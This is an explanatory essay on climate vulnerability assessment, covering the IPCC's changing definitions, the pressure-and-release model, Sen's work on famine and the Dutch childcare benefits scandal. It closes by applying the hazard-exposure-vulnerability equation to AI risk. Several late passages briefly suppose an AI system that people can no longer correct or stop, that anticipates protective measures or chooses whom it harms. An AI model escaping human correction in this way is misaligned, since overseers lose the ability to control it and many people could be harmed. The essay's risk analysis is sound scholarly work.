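# Climate vulnerability assessment applied to AI risk: what it shows and what it hides

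## What a climate vulnerability assessment is, and how its central definition changed

A climate vulnerability assessment is a study of who or what a changing climate is likely to harm, and why. It can cover a village, a fishing fleet, a forest, a city's buildings or a whole country. Assessors gather evidence on the floods, droughts or storms that may come, the people and property in their way, and why the same weather harms some of those people more than others. The result may be a score, a map or a written account. Since about 2022, researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence have borrowed the method's vocabulary to ask which workers, groups and countries advanced AI could harm. That vocabulary is less settled than it looks from outside. In 2012 the field's main authority removed exposure from its definition of vulnerability, which had three components, but few climate researchers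 followed.

### What assessments are for

That authority is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded in 1988 to review climate research for governments. The preface to the IPCC's *Climate Change 2022* (2022) describes how government delegates approve each summary for policymakers line by line. A word like "vulnerable" can therefore have diplomatic consequences. In 2022 the panel estimated that 3.3 to 3.6 billion people, nearly half of humanity, live in contexts highly vulnerable to climate change. According to PreventionWeb's *Mapping vulnerability*, many national representatives found the map behind that number misleading. It was left out of the summary, though a version remains in the full report.

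Most assessments are smaller, and public bodies commission many of them. In England, the Peak District National Park Authority's *Climate Change Vulnerability Assessment* sought to establish the current condition of each feature of the park and whether it had been improving or declining. An Indian state government's page, *Vulnerability assessment*, gives a common reason for paying for such work: vulnerability is the part of the problem that a government can do something about.

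Climate vulnerability assessments inform different kinds of decisions. Füssel (2005), in *Vulnerability in Climate Change Research*, sorted these into how far to cut emissions, how to adapt, and how to compensate countries that suffer far more from climate change than they contributed to it. The question of compensation had drawn little interest at the time. A government weighing emission cuts wants an estimate of the damage that would remain after people had adapted as well as they could. A district planner wants to know why some residents already fare worse than their neighbours in today's weather. These questions require different studies. Researchers call what the first study measures outcome vulnerability and what the second measures contextual vulnerability.

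Methods also vary with the decision. According to *Clarifying vulnerability definitions and assessments using formalisation*, some assessors project harm under possible futures, some measure the present capacity to reduce harm, and some do both. In *Determinants of Risk*, Cardona, van Aalst and colleagues (2012) described methods ranging from worldwide statistical comparisons to discussions with residents of one village. They thought numbers alone would miss much of what makes people vulnerable and that assessors should add qualitative work.

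Füssel concluded that a claim about vulnerability has to name the system, the hazard, the thing of value under threat and the period. His example is the question of whether Florida or Tibet is more vulnerable to climate change. Someone concerned with lives might pick Tibet, where long droughts threaten the survival of nomads and subsistence farmers, while someone concerned with money might pick Florida, which has a lot of capital on a low coast. Florida also looks more vulnerable today because hurricanes already hit it, but Tibet may look more vulnerable late in the century, when many of the glaciers that feed its rivers could be gone. Cardona and colleagues made a related criticism of writers who call women, children or the elderly "vulnerable" without saying to what.

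### The terms, in one flood

On a hypothetical street beside a river that overflows every few years, a vegetable seller rents a ground-floor room with earth walls and keeps a cart in the yard. Next door, a dentist owns a concrete house, sleeps upstairs and pays for flood insurance. A schoolteacher lives on the hill above.

Lavell, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2012), in *Climate Change*, used *hazard* for the threat, such as a flood that may come, and not for the physical event itself. In their usage, high water in an empty valley is an event but not a hazard, because it threatens nobody.

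*Exposure* is the presence of people, livelihoods or property where the flood could reach. The seller, the dentist, both homes and the cart are exposed, but the teacher's house is not. People outside the flood's reach can also be exposed because, as Lavell and colleagues pointed out, a drought or flood in one place can cause food insecurity in another through the market. If the flood ruins the fields that supply the town, the teacher has some exposure too.

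*Sensitivity* is how much harm a given amount of contact does. Half a metre of water can bring down an earth wall but only dirty a concrete one. The IPCC's definition also covers benefits, such as those a farmer downstream may get from the silt.

*Coping capacity* is the ability to get through a shock with what is already at hand, such as savings, a cousin with a spare room, or neighbours who help push the cart uphill. *Adaptive capacity* is the ability to make changes so that the next flood does less damage. The dentist can raise the electrical sockets or sell up and leave, but the seller rents and cannot rebuild the walls.

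People often treat these two capacities as one, and some climate researchers count coping as part of adapting. Cardona and colleagues kept them apart because coping usually refers to what people do after an event and adapting to what they do before one. Being able to cope does not imply being able to adapt, and the two can even conflict. If the seller sells the cart to buy food in the week after the flood, the family has coped but has less to adapt with. Researchers have argued for years over whether coping is a step towards adaptation or leaves people worse off.

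Since 2012, the IPCC has used *vulnerability* to mean the propensity to be harmed, which combines sensitivity with a lack of both capacities. The seller is highly vulnerable. The dentist is close to an example from Cardona and colleagues, in which someone lives on a floodplain but has enough money to alter the building and their own habits, and so is exposed without being vulnerable. The IPCC's definition before 2012 did not allow for such a person as easily.

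### Exposure as a part of vulnerability

The IPCC's *Glossary of Terms*, an annex to its 2001 report on impacts, has a two-sentence entry for vulnerability. The first sentence makes it the degree to which a system is "susceptible to, or unable to cope with," the adverse effects of a changing climate. The second calls it "a function of the character, magnitude, and rate of climate variation" that the system meets, of its sensitivity, and of its adaptive capacity. In symbols:

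V = f(E, S, AC)

Vulnerability rises with exposure E and sensitivity S, and falls as adaptive capacity AC grows. The panel did not specify f.

The same glossary defines exposure by the kind of significant variation in climate that a system meets, and by how much of it the system meets. Exposure in this formula therefore measures the climate stress itself, rather than presence in a floodplain. On the riverside street, exposure would include how deep the water gets and how often it comes. Researchers who follow this definition use indicators such as the length of heatwaves or the intensity of drought.

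The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007) kept the definition almost word for word. The only change anyone seems to have discussed is in the first sentence, where "susceptible to, or unable to cope" became "susceptible to, and unable to cope". Sharma and Ravindranath (2019), in *Applying IPCC 2014 framework for hazard-specific vulnerability assessment under climate change*, cite an earlier paper by Füssel and Klein to explain the change: with "or", the entry could be read as two alternative definitions, one about sensitivity and one about inability to adapt, whereas the panel wanted both to be factors of vulnerability.

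Even in 2001, exposure did not fit entirely neatly into the formula. The opening chapter of that year's IPCC report, *Impacts, Adaptation and Vulnerability*, lists exposure to climatic hazards as one of the three determinants. But within two sentences it leaves exposure out, describing a highly vulnerable system as one that reacts badly to modest changes in climate and has very little ability to adapt.

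There was still a good reason to include exposure in the definition, and Füssel gave the fullest defence of it. Disaster specialists usually study a hazard where it strikes. If the hazard is a windstorm, the wind speed over the town describes the threat well enough, and vulnerability can refer just to how well the buildings withstand it. Global warming, however, is a single hazard with different effects in different places. Suppose two identical farming districts lie on different continents, and the same rise in global temperature brings less rain to one and more to the other. Warming may ruin the first and help the second. Anyone comparing countries' vulnerability "to global climate change" therefore needs a term for how the global change shows up locally, which Füssel called the regional exposure factor. Read this way, the IPCC's vulnerability is the level of risk a place faces for a given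 amount of global warming.

He also thought some critics had misread the panel's definition, which covered long-term vulnerability to one particular hazard, as a new definition of the word for every purpose.

### Exposure on its own

In the methods chapter of its 2007 *Fourth Assessment Report*, the IPCC recorded criticism of the definition. Some researchers wanted to include social vulnerability, and others wanted to reconcile the concept with ordinary risk assessment. The IPCC changed the definition five years later, in a special report on extreme events and disasters. It undertook that report by agreement with the UN's disaster-reduction secretariat and with support from the Norwegian government, to bring together two groups of researchers who used different terms for overlapping problems.

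Disaster researchers had used the idea of vulnerability since the 1970s, largely to argue against purely physical explanations of loss, since a bigger storm does not reliably cause a bigger disaster. Hewitt, whose 1983 critique Lavell and colleagues cited, called such explanations "physicalist". Plenty of evidence supported him. DesInventar, a database set up by researchers in Latin America, had recorded tens of thousands of small and medium disasters in 29 countries, and many of the disasters in such records began with weather that was not statistically unusual.

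This argument is hard to state in the language of the 2001 glossary. The glossary counts the violence of the storm as part of vulnerability, so it makes little sense to say that vulnerability explains the loss better than the storm does. Disaster researchers didn't have this problem because they had a separate term for the storm, hazard, and treated hazard and vulnerability as independent contributors to *risk*. They also used "susceptibility" or "fragility" for what climate researchers called sensitivity, and "lack of resilience" for what climate researchers called a lack of coping and adaptive capacity.

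The argument is weaker for the rarest and most violent events. Cardona and colleagues stated with high confidence that the intensity of these events and the exposure to them explain more of the loss than vulnerability does. A large enough wave can drown people with low vulnerability too. Vulnerability matters more as events become milder and more frequent.

Some people at the IPCC were unhappy with how much the draft borrowed from disaster risk management. In a review comment that the IPCC published, Thomas Stocker, writing for the working group on physical science, objected that many sections of the second chapter read more like a textbook introduction to that field than an assessment, and that the chapter's executive summary mentioned climate change only once. Another comment asked for the first two chapters to define their key terms consistently.

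In the published version Lavell and colleagues printed the 2007 definition alongside their own, so that readers could see the difference. Theirs makes vulnerability "the propensity or predisposition to be adversely affected", an internal characteristic of whoever or whatever suffers the effect. They treated it as independent of physical events. Exposure became a matter of location, the presence of people and things in places that an event could damage. The scheme then has two levels:

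Risk = g(hazard, exposure, vulnerability)

Vulnerability = h(sensitivity, lack of capacity to cope and adapt)

The IPCC adopted this arrangement in its next full assessment, in 2014, and broadened exposure to cover species and ecosystems as well as people and property. It kept the arrangement in its 2022 report, *Impacts, Adaptation and Vulnerability*, but added people's responses to climate change as a source of risk alongside hazard, exposure and vulnerability. The World Bank uses the three-part version in its climate glossary.

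Sharma and Ravindranath argued that the new definition is more practical. Under the old one, an assessor has to begin by describing a future hazard from past records or climate models, which give only an approximation. Under the new one, the assessor can begin with weaknesses that exist today, such as farms without irrigation or households without insurance. A local government can change these weaknesses, but no one can control a cloudburst in the short run. Sharma and Ravindranath answered the objection that people are always vulnerable *to* something by saying that the assessor should choose indicators with a particular hazard in mind. A lack of irrigation, for example, is a good indicator of how a farming district would fare in a drought but a poor one for unseasonal rain.

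This seems right, but exposure and vulnerability are harder to separate in practice. The same authors use the distance of people's dwellings from the sea as an indicator of sensitivity to a sea surge. Since exposure is now supposed to mean location, that indicator looks very much like exposure. They also count putting houses on stilts as a way to reduce exposure, whereas in Cardona and colleagues' example, altering the building left the floodplain resident exposed but not vulnerable. Two careful assessors could therefore disagree about whether stilts reduce exposure or vulnerability.

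A second difficulty is that the 2012 report is inconsistent about whether vulnerability depends on exposure. Cardona and colleagues wrote that a person must be exposed to an extreme event in order to be vulnerable to it. On the next page they wrote that when a hazard reaches a new area, it reveals vulnerability that was already there. The second statement fits better with the idea of vulnerability as an internal property, and it is more useful to anyone worried about hazards that have not happened yet. But an internal property can still change. Lavell and colleagues noted that repeated small disasters wear away a community's livelihoods and leave it more vulnerable to the next one, so hazards and vulnerability affect each other even when they are defined separately.

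### Two towns

An invented example shows how much the choice of definition can affect the result. Suppose assessors score two towns for flooding from 0 to 1, where a higher score is always worse. Town A lies mostly on the floodplain but is well built and fairly rich. Town B has only a few streets near the river, but it has poor housing and little money for repairs. For simplicity, assume that the same exposure score applies under both definitions, and that vulnerability under each definition is a plain average of its components.

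| | Town A | Town B |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Sensitivity | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Lack of capacity | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Vulnerability, 2001 and 2007 definition | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Vulnerability, definition since 2012 | 0.35 | 0.60 |

Under the old definition, town A is more vulnerable, with a score of (0.9 + 0.4 + 0.3) / 3 = 0.53 against B's (0.3 + 0.6 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.50. Under the new definition, B is much more vulnerable, with a score of (0.6 + 0.6) / 2 = 0.60 against A's (0.4 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.35. The ranking reverses even though neither town has changed. A ranks higher under the old definition only because of its exposure score, and the towns would tie if that score were 0.8.

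A minister awarding one grant "to the most vulnerable town" would choose A under the old IPCC definition and B under the new one. Exposure still counts under the new definition, but as part of risk rather than vulnerability. If both towns face the same hazard and we simply multiply exposure by the new vulnerability, A scores about 0.32 and B 0.18, so A is still at greater risk from the next flood. The new definition also helps explain each town's risk, which comes mainly from location in A and mainly from the state of houses and finances in B. A flood wall would therefore do more for A, while better housing and some savings would do more for B and would keep helping if the river changed course.

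The example also shows what it means for a new hazard to reveal vulnerability. If heavier rainfall raises B's exposure to 0.9, its vulnerability under the old definition rises from 0.50 to 0.70, even though its residents are no frailer. Under the new definition, its vulnerability stays at 0.60, while its risk, calculated by the same multiplication, triples to 0.54, well above A's. Anyone who had considered only present risk would have ranked B second and taken no action there.

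### How many researchers changed over

Very few studies adopted the IPCC's revised concept of vulnerability. In *Has the IPCC's revised vulnerability concept been well adopted?*, Estoque, Ishtiaque and colleagues (2022) searched a large database of journals for articles from 2017 to 2020 with both "climate" and "vulnerability" (or its plural) in the title. They started with 2017 to give researchers time to absorb the 2014 report. The search returned 600 articles, and 464 remained after they dropped those that had no clear concept of vulnerability, including some that used the word only in the title.

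Of these, 201 articles (43%) used the IPCC's old concept, 241 (52%) used a concept other than the IPCC's two, and only 16 (about 3%) used the new one. The remaining six had arrived at something like the new concept without citing the IPCC for it. Even the articles that used the new concept did so loosely. According to the reviewers' table, six of the 16 did not sort their indicators into sensitivity and capacity.

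Most of the articles gave no reason for their choice, so Estoque and colleagues could only suggest explanations. Conservation biologists had widely adopted the old concept and stayed with it out of habit. Researchers in other fields kept it so that they could compare their results with earlier studies, and some projects had begun before 2014. Other researchers had read the new reports and interpreted them in their own way. A fair number seem to have been confused, since they cited the 2014 report for the formula it had abandoned. Many did not cite the newer reports at all and may not have known that anything had changed. The reviewers partly blamed the IPCC, which never explained how to apply the new concept or whether it replaced the old one, and left both questions open again in 2022.

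The 3% probably understates the influence of the change. Researchers who adopted the new scheme would have tended to call their work a *risk* assessment, and a search for "vulnerability" in titles would miss many of those, as Estoque and colleagues acknowledged. The 52% is in some ways more informative, because it shows that more than half of the researchers who put "vulnerability" in a title used neither of the IPCC's definitions. Readers therefore have to check how a vulnerability score was calculated before they can interpret it.

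The same precaution applies to AI, where the hazards differ more than floods and droughts do. This report uses four kinds of harm as test cases. The first is job displacement, in which employers use AI for work they used to pay people to do. The second is harm to individuals from systems already in use, such as a faulty screening program that wrongly denies somebody a benefit or a loan. The third is AI-assisted attacks, such as criminals breaking into a hospital's computers with a model's help. The fourth is catastrophe from loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop a very capable AI system and it does enormous damage. Clerks are recognisably exposed to job displacement, and hospitals to attacks, but it is hard to say who would be less exposed to a loss of control.

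## Vulnerability as a product of social causes

If bigger storms do not reliably cause bigger disasters, something besides a storm's size must explain who dies. Since the 1970s, many disaster researchers have looked for the explanation in how a society distributes land, work, money and power, often long before the storm. The best-known argument of this kind came from an economist writing about hunger.

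### Famine without much of a food shortage

In *Poverty and Famines* (1981), Amartya Sen attacked the prevailing view that famines were mainly caused by food shortages from drought, flood or war. His main case was the Bengal famine of 1943, in which he estimated that about three million people died. On his figures, the province's food supply that year was only about 5% below the average of the previous five years, and 13% above its level in 1941, when there was no famine. But wartime spending and hoarding had pushed up the price of rice sharply, and rural labourers' pay had lagged far behind.

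Sen used *entitlement* to mean what a person can lawfully obtain. It depends on what the person owns, including the ability to work, and on what others will give in exchange. A labourer who buys all her food can buy only as much rice as her wage divided by its price, and she goes hungry if that is less than she needs. If the price triples while her wage rises by half, she can buy half as much rice as before (1.5 / 3 = 0.5), even if the province has as much rice as it did. In Bengal, farm labourers and fishermen suffered terribly, while sharecroppers, who took their share of the harvest in rice, did much better.

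Sen accepted that weather played a part. In Bangladesh in 1974, floods put labourers out of work just as rice became more expensive, though by his estimate more food was available per person that year than in any other from 1971 to 1975. Some economists, notably Peter Bowbrick, have disputed Sen's crop figures for Bengal, and the shortage there may have been worse than he thought. But a shortage alone would not explain why hunger varied so closely with people's occupations.

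In *Violent silence* (2022), the geographer Jesse Ribot argues that simplistic explanations of famine made it harder to prevent, and that people now make the same mistake about climate. In his view, blaming every crisis that follows a drought on the drought hides the other causes, and so hides possible ways to protect people.

### The pressure-and-release model

Piers Blaikie, Terry Cannon, Ian Davis and Ben Wisner turned this style of explanation into a general model in 1994. The revised edition of *At Risk* (Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues, 2003) defines vulnerability as the characteristics of people and their situation that affect how well they can anticipate, cope with, resist and recover from a natural hazard. In the model, a disaster is like a nutcracker, with a hazard pressing on people from one side and a sequence of social causes pressing from the other.

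The sequence starts with *root causes*, the arrangements that determine who gets land and money and whom the government listens to. *(Re-) conceptualising vulnerability as a part of risk in global health emergency* (Hammer, Brainard and colleagues, 2019) describes these as mostly static, at least over the length of an emergency response. *Dynamic pressures* are the processes that turn these arrangements into particular dangers. The model's examples include rapid urban growth, deforestation and a lack of local investment or press freedom. *Unsafe conditions* are those already present when the hazard strikes, such as a flimsy house on a steep slope or a family with no income on any day it cannot work.

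A landslide shows how the stages connect. Suppose a few owners hold most of the good land in and around a city (root cause). Thousands of people arrive looking for work and rents rise (dynamic pressure), so the newcomers build houses in a ravine (unsafe condition). Three days of rain then set off a landslide, but the houses are in its path because of concentrated land ownership and rising rents.

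Wisner and colleagues compare the hillside slums of Rio de Janeiro and Caracas with Topanga Canyon, a wealthy part of greater Los Angeles where heavy rain also washes houses away. An executive in the canyon may live there for the view, and usually has insurance and somewhere else to go. A street trader lives in the slum because it is the nearest affordable place to customers, and may lose everything, including work tools, if the house slides. The need to live near work also helps explain why many working-class residents of Mexico City refused to move to the outskirts after the 1985 earthquake. Safer housing there would have meant bus fares that took a large part of their income, which an engineer who looked only at the unsafe condition would probably have missed.

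Wisner, Blaikie and colleagues, in *Introduction to Vulnerability and Risk*, an extract from the same book, write the model as a "pseudo-equation":

R = H × V

Risk is hazard times vulnerability, so if either is zero there is no disaster. The "release" in the model's name is the fall in risk when vulnerability falls. Hammer and colleagues go further and write vulnerability as root causes times dynamic pressures times unsafe conditions. Taken literally, this means that removing any one of the three eliminates vulnerability, which seems too strong, because a badly built house stays dangerous for years after the housing market that produced it has changed. But they offer their equations as a way of thinking about risk, not necessarily as something to calculate.

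Disaster statistics give some support to the social side of the model. Wisner and colleagues cite Red Cross figures on 2,557 disasters triggered by natural events between 1991 and 2000. The average disaster killed 1,052 people in countries that scored low on the UN's Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, and 23 people in countries that scored high. Average money losses were greater in the high-scoring countries, at $636 million per disaster compared with $79 million, since rich countries have more to lose. These averages do not control for the hazard, and part of the gap in deaths may come from drought, by far the deadliest hazard of the twentieth century in the book's figures. But weather and geology alone would be hard pressed to explain a gap of about 45 to 1.

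*At Risk* leaves out technological hazards, such as the Chernobyl and Bhopal accidents, because it aims to show that people help cause disasters usually blamed on nature, and the human causes of a chemical plant explosion are already obvious. This doesn't rule out using its model for AI, and the book treats vulnerability assessment as relevant to technological disasters too. Hammer and colleagues have since adapted the model to epidemics, adding pressures such as armed conflict and unsafe conditions such as low vaccine coverage.

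### One drought, two kinds of vulnerability

Climate research has the same division between starting from the hazard and starting from society. O'Brien and colleagues described it in a 2007 article, and Füssel (2009) adopts their terms in *Review and quantitative analysis of indices of climate change exposure, adaptive capacity*. Outcome vulnerability is the harm that remains after feasible adaptation, and contextual vulnerability is the conditions within a community that make it susceptible to many hazards.

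Michael Watts studied a drought in northern Nigeria and called it at most a catalyst. As Malm (2023) recounts in *The dialectics of disaster*, Watts found that households with large herds and other assets came through, while poorer households in the same region did not. The poorer households sold animals while prices were falling, borrowed on bad terms and sometimes gave up land to richer neighbours.

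A researcher measuring outcome vulnerability would start by projecting how much drier the region will be in 2050, then estimate how much less grain it will yield and how much of that loss new seeds or irrigation could prevent. The remaining loss is the region's vulnerability. The study could inform a decision about cutting emissions, breeding drought-tolerant crops or compensating Nigeria. A researcher studying contextual vulnerability would start with the village today and ask why one family kept its land while the family next door lost it. The remedies might be cheaper credit, a public grain store or firmer rights to land, all of which would also help in a flood or a slump in crop prices.

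In a table comparing the two approaches, Füssel notes that adaptive capacity determines vulnerability in the outcome reading, whereas vulnerability determines adaptive capacity in the contextual one. In the Nigerian village, an outcome study might count drought-tolerant seed as a feasible adaptation and subtract its benefit from the expected loss. That would be wrong for a family that cannot buy the seed because it is already in debt. A contextual study could describe the debts accurately and still miss that by 2050 the region might be too dry for the crop, whoever owned the land.

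Füssel classed the IPCC's 2007 definition as outcome vulnerability. The definition the IPCC has used since 2012 is closer to the contextual kind because it leaves out the climate stress. But an assessor can follow the new definition and still produce only a list of present weaknesses, such as households with few cattle or no savings. Ribot writes in *Risk and Blame in the Anthropocene* (2013) that vulnerabilities "do not just fall from the sky," and objects in *Causa y responsabilidad* that people who study climate risk often give some weight to poverty or a lack of capacity but seldom ask why capacity is lacking or why social protection failed.

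Relief agencies carry checklists of vulnerable groups. Wisner and colleagues, who are among the critics of this practice, accept that a list is useful to an aid worker who has two days to hand out grain. They object that a correlation between, say, widowhood and hunger does not show how one led to the other. If widows go hungry because custom gives the land to a husband's brothers, sending grain every year will not prevent them from going hungry again.

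### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

None of this work was about computers, so this section also tries the model on a harm that involved software. Since 2005 the Dutch state has paid a large part of many working parents' childcare costs. It pays in advance, and the tax administration settles the correct amount after the year ends. Over more than a decade, the administration wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay sums that were often in the tens of thousands of euros. An early official estimate of about 26,000 affected parents has since grown. Many fell deep into debt, and some lost their homes. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later.

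The benefit rules are the best candidate for a root cause. Parents had to pay a share of the childcare bill. The tax administration read the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their whole share had no right to any of the benefit, and the country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until October 2019. Suppose a year of childcare cost €10,000, of which the state paid €9,000, and a mother could show receipts for only €800 of her €1,000. A proportionate rule might have cost her about €200. Under the all-or-nothing rule she owed €9,000, or 45 times as much. The law had no hardship clause to let officials make exceptions.

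The enforcement policy acted as a dynamic pressure. In 2013 Dutch television reported that a gang had brought people from Bulgaria to claim benefits they were not entitled to, and politicians demanded a crackdown. The tax administration expanded its anti-fraud work. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), that work had to recover enough money to cover its costs, which gave officials a reason to prefer large claims. Special teams also investigated whole childcare agencies and stopped payments to the parents who used them.

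The unsafe conditions were the families' finances and their lack of recourse. A low-income household received a benefit that was large relative to its earnings and had little saved to repay it if the state wanted the money back. Parents often could not find out what they had done wrong. Some waited years for an answer to an objection, and some who asked for their files received pages that were almost entirely blacked out. If the administration decided that a parent had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, it refused the usual instalment plan.

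The hazard was a false suspicion of fraud, which came partly from a risk-scoring algorithm. From 2013 the tax administration used a model trained on past applications to predict which new ones were likely to contain errors. Staff examined the applications with the highest scores, but Amnesty found that they were given no explanation for those scores. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found that one of the model's indicators was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality, and judged this unlawful and discriminatory.

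The algorithm should not get most of the blame. A high score sent a form to an official, and with a proportionate rule and a working appeal, most mistaken scores would have led only to some paperwork. The rule also did great harm without the algorithm. Demands for full repayment began before 2013, and many parents came under suspicion because of the agency they used rather than a score. Calling the affair an algorithm scandal is therefore a bit like blaming the Nigerian drought for the lost land. The algorithm is still to blame for singling out additional people, partly by nationality.

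The case does not fit the model perfectly, partly because the all-or-nothing rule could count as either vulnerability or hazard. If the hazard is a false suspicion, the rule is part of vulnerability, because it determines how much harm a suspicion does, but if the hazard is a demand for €9,000, the rule is part of the hazard. Parliament should change the rule under either classification, but two assessors could give the same family different vulnerability scores. The larger problem is that the state contributed to both the hazard and the vulnerability, by producing the suspicion and leaving the families without recourse.

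Malm makes the same criticism of the model as applied to climate. In the 1970s, Wisner and other early vulnerability researchers reasoned that disasters must be increasing because people were becoming more vulnerable, since extreme weather had not become more likely. Global warming undermined that premise, because societies now help produce the weather as well as the vulnerability. Malm's example is Khuzestan, the Iranian province where British explorers first struck oil in the Middle East. In the summer of 2021, after rainfall in the region had dropped to 15% of its average, crowds in Khuzestan shouted that they were thirsty.

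The Dutch model was older and far simpler than today's AI. It sorted applications, and people did almost everything else. If an advanced system replaced it, the root cause and the dynamic pressure could stay the same, since the benefit law and the politics of fraud do not depend on the software. A more accurate system would accuse fewer innocent people per thousand checks, but each one it did accuse would still owe €9,000.

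AI might also allow many more checks, since the number of staff limited how many files the Dutch office could examine. The hazard could then grow even as the technology improved. Suppose, with invented figures, that officials examine 10,000 files a year and wrongly accuse the parents in 20% of them, or 2,000 families. An AI system that examined 500,000 files and wrongly accused the parents in only 1% of them would accuse 5,000 families.

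Recourse is harder to predict. An office could let the same system write the accusation and answer the appeal, and parents might then never reach anyone able to overrule it. Or a parent could use an AI assistant to find the missing receipt and draft a good objection in an evening. That would help only if the law required the office to read the objection and allowed it to waive the debt.

### How far the explanation reaches

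Critics have long complained that causal chains of this kind have no natural end. Wisner and colleagues trace Mexico City's vulnerability back to 1521, and count the Spanish decision to build the city on a drained lake bed as a root cause. They add that the same process can be a root cause or a dynamic pressure, depending on how long ago it happened. By contrast, a framework that covers ecosystems as well as people left out root causes, partly because the analysis was already complicated enough, according to *Reflections on a vulnerability framework for sustainability science*.

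A sensible place to stop tracing causes is the earliest link that somebody could have changed and for which there is evidence of how it led to the harm. In the Dutch case, that is probably the benefit law and the way the court read it. Parliament could have added a hardship clause in any year, and did so in 2020. Nobody needs the earlier history of Dutch welfare politics to see what went wrong. Wisner and colleagues report that a reviewer, Haghebaert, wondered whether the search for root causes distracts from more modest state measures that save lives. Stopping at this link partly addresses that worry, but the search must still sometimes distract from immediate help, such as an instalment plan for a parent who needed one that week and could not get it.

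Two other critics, Middleton and O'Keefe, said the theory yields only a tautology: poverty and a lack of resources make people vulnerable, so people who are poor and lack resources are vulnerable. Wisner and colleagues replied that their analysis often reveals a vicious circle, in which each disaster leaves people less able to withstand the next, and that this is not a tautology. They are right as long as researchers measure poverty and vulnerability separately. If low income is the only evidence that a family is vulnerable, saying that poverty made it vulnerable adds nothing.

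Causal accounts are also hard to compare across places. Füssel's 2009 review notes that an indicator of household vulnerability designed for Mozambique may be largely irrelevant in Germany, and a causal history is even more specific to a place. One response has been to standardise the questions. *Forensic Investigations of Disasters (FORIN)* (Oliver-Smith, Alcántara-Ayala and colleagues, 2016) is a guide to investigating the root causes of disasters, and PreventionWeb's *The FORIN project* presents case studies from Taiwan, the Philippines and the United States. Readers can use such studies to see whether weak government or poor planning played a similar part in each place. However, the studies do not produce the ranking that an international fund will still want when it has to divide its money among fifty countries.

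The remaining objection is that some hazards are severe enough to kill even well-protected people, and it matters most for the worst AI risks. In 1986 a cloud of carbon dioxide rose from Lake Nyos in Cameroon and killed 1,700 people in the surrounding villages as they slept, rich and poor alike. Wisner and colleagues accept that vulnerability explains little about this disaster. They say much the same of the great plagues, and they leave nuclear war out of their book. They defend their approach by arguing that such events are rare.

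Malm disputes the historian Dipesh Chakrabarty's claim that the climate crisis offers "no lifeboats" for the rich, which he thinks is true only in the very long run. Because warming is gradual, he argues, poor people suffer first and most, while there is still time to slow it down. He contrasts this with an asteroid strike. A catastrophe from loss of control of AI could resemble either. If an AI system did its damage over years, through markets and government offices, the early losses might well fall on people like the Dutch parents. A sudden and total catastrophe would leave few differences in people's losses for social causes to explain.

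Studying social causes would still be useful in that case, because people build AI systems, whereas Lake Nyos formed naturally. A researcher could ask what led a company to deploy a system it could not control, just as one can ask why a benefits office adopted a crude score. But the answer would explain the hazard and reveal little about who was vulnerable to it. Hammer and colleagues see an advantage in working on vulnerability when the hazard is unknown, since some protections help against many dangers. A hospital that can run on paper for a week will get through most cyberattacks better, whoever or whatever is behind them. Such a precaution is much harder to name against an AI system that can anticipate it.

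## Hazard: moving the risk equation from weather to AI

Disaster researchers often write risk as hazard times vulnerability, and the IPCC adds exposure as a third factor. Since 2022, several groups of AI researchers have used the same equation with an AI system as the hazard. Much of it applies to AI without trouble. But the equation can lead assessors to judge each factor separately, which is hard when an AI system can choose whom it harms.

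### The equation in AI research

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, took the equation from safety engineering rather than climate research. They were mainly concerned with existential risks, which could permanently curtail humanity's potential, and thought that AI researchers discussed these risks without a clear vocabulary. They wrote:

Risk = Hazard × Exposure × Vulnerability

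Hazard here means how severe and how common a danger is, while exposure and vulnerability mean roughly what they have meant in IPCC reports since 2012. The owner of a chemical plant, for example, could reduce hazard by using less dangerous chemicals, exposure by building the plant far from any town, or vulnerability by giving the workers protective clothing.

Hendrycks and Mazeika call the equation "notional" and add that the multiplication sign only indicates interaction, so a planner cannot conclude from it that halving exposure halves the risk. The equation is mainly useful for giving the planner three places to look for a remedy.

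They also offer a longer version that divides the product by the ability to cope. They note that if people lost control of a very capable AI system, the ability to cope might be zero, which would make the risk infinite. This conveys how bad an unrecoverable disaster would be, but it doesn't help compare two of them. A catastrophe with a one in ten chance and another with a one in ten thousand chance would both have infinite risk.

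Another measure in the same paper works better here. It counts the "nines" in a system's reliability, so a system that works 99% of the time has two nines and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. The number of nines is k = −log₁₀(1 − p), where p is the probability of success. Each extra nine makes failure ten times less likely, which is a clear gain even if failure would be permanent. But this measure covers only the hazard and leaves out exposure and vulnerability.

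### Which factor matters most

In *AI-Related Risk*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) split risk into three factors, an approach they borrowed directly from disaster research. They were dissatisfied with the EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems by their level of risk, because it defines risk only as the probability of harm combined with its severity. They argued that using three factors makes it easier to see that AI systems can be risky for different reasons.

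A program that looks for skin cancer is risky mainly because of the hazard, since a missed tumour can kill. A recommender system, which picks videos or products for a website's users, does little harm with any one suggestion. Its risk comes mainly from exposure, because it influences practically everyone on a popular platform, and small effects on privacy or addiction add up. Social robots, which keep older people company or help to teach autistic children, make mostly social errors, such as misreading an emotion, and only a few people use each robot, in a controlled setting. Zanotti and colleagues worry about these robots because the people who use them are so vulnerable.

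These are judgements, not measurements. If risk were literally the product of its factors, none could matter more than another, because halving any of them would halve the risk. The claim that one factor matters more makes better sense as a comparison with other AI systems, or as advice about where to look for a remedy. Cutting the number of users would greatly reduce the risk from a recommender system but not the risk from a care-home robot. Zanotti and colleagues recognise that the factors can also combine, for instance when a recommender system exploits its users' weaknesses to sell them things.

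### The IPCC's scheme and the AI Act

Novelli, Casolari and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Assessment*, took their scheme from the IPCC and the climate research that followed it. They had a different complaint about the draft AI Act. It put each system into one of four categories (unacceptable, high, limited or minimal risk), largely according to its area of use. They proposed assessing realistic scenarios instead, so that the same system could be high-risk in one setting and limited-risk in another.

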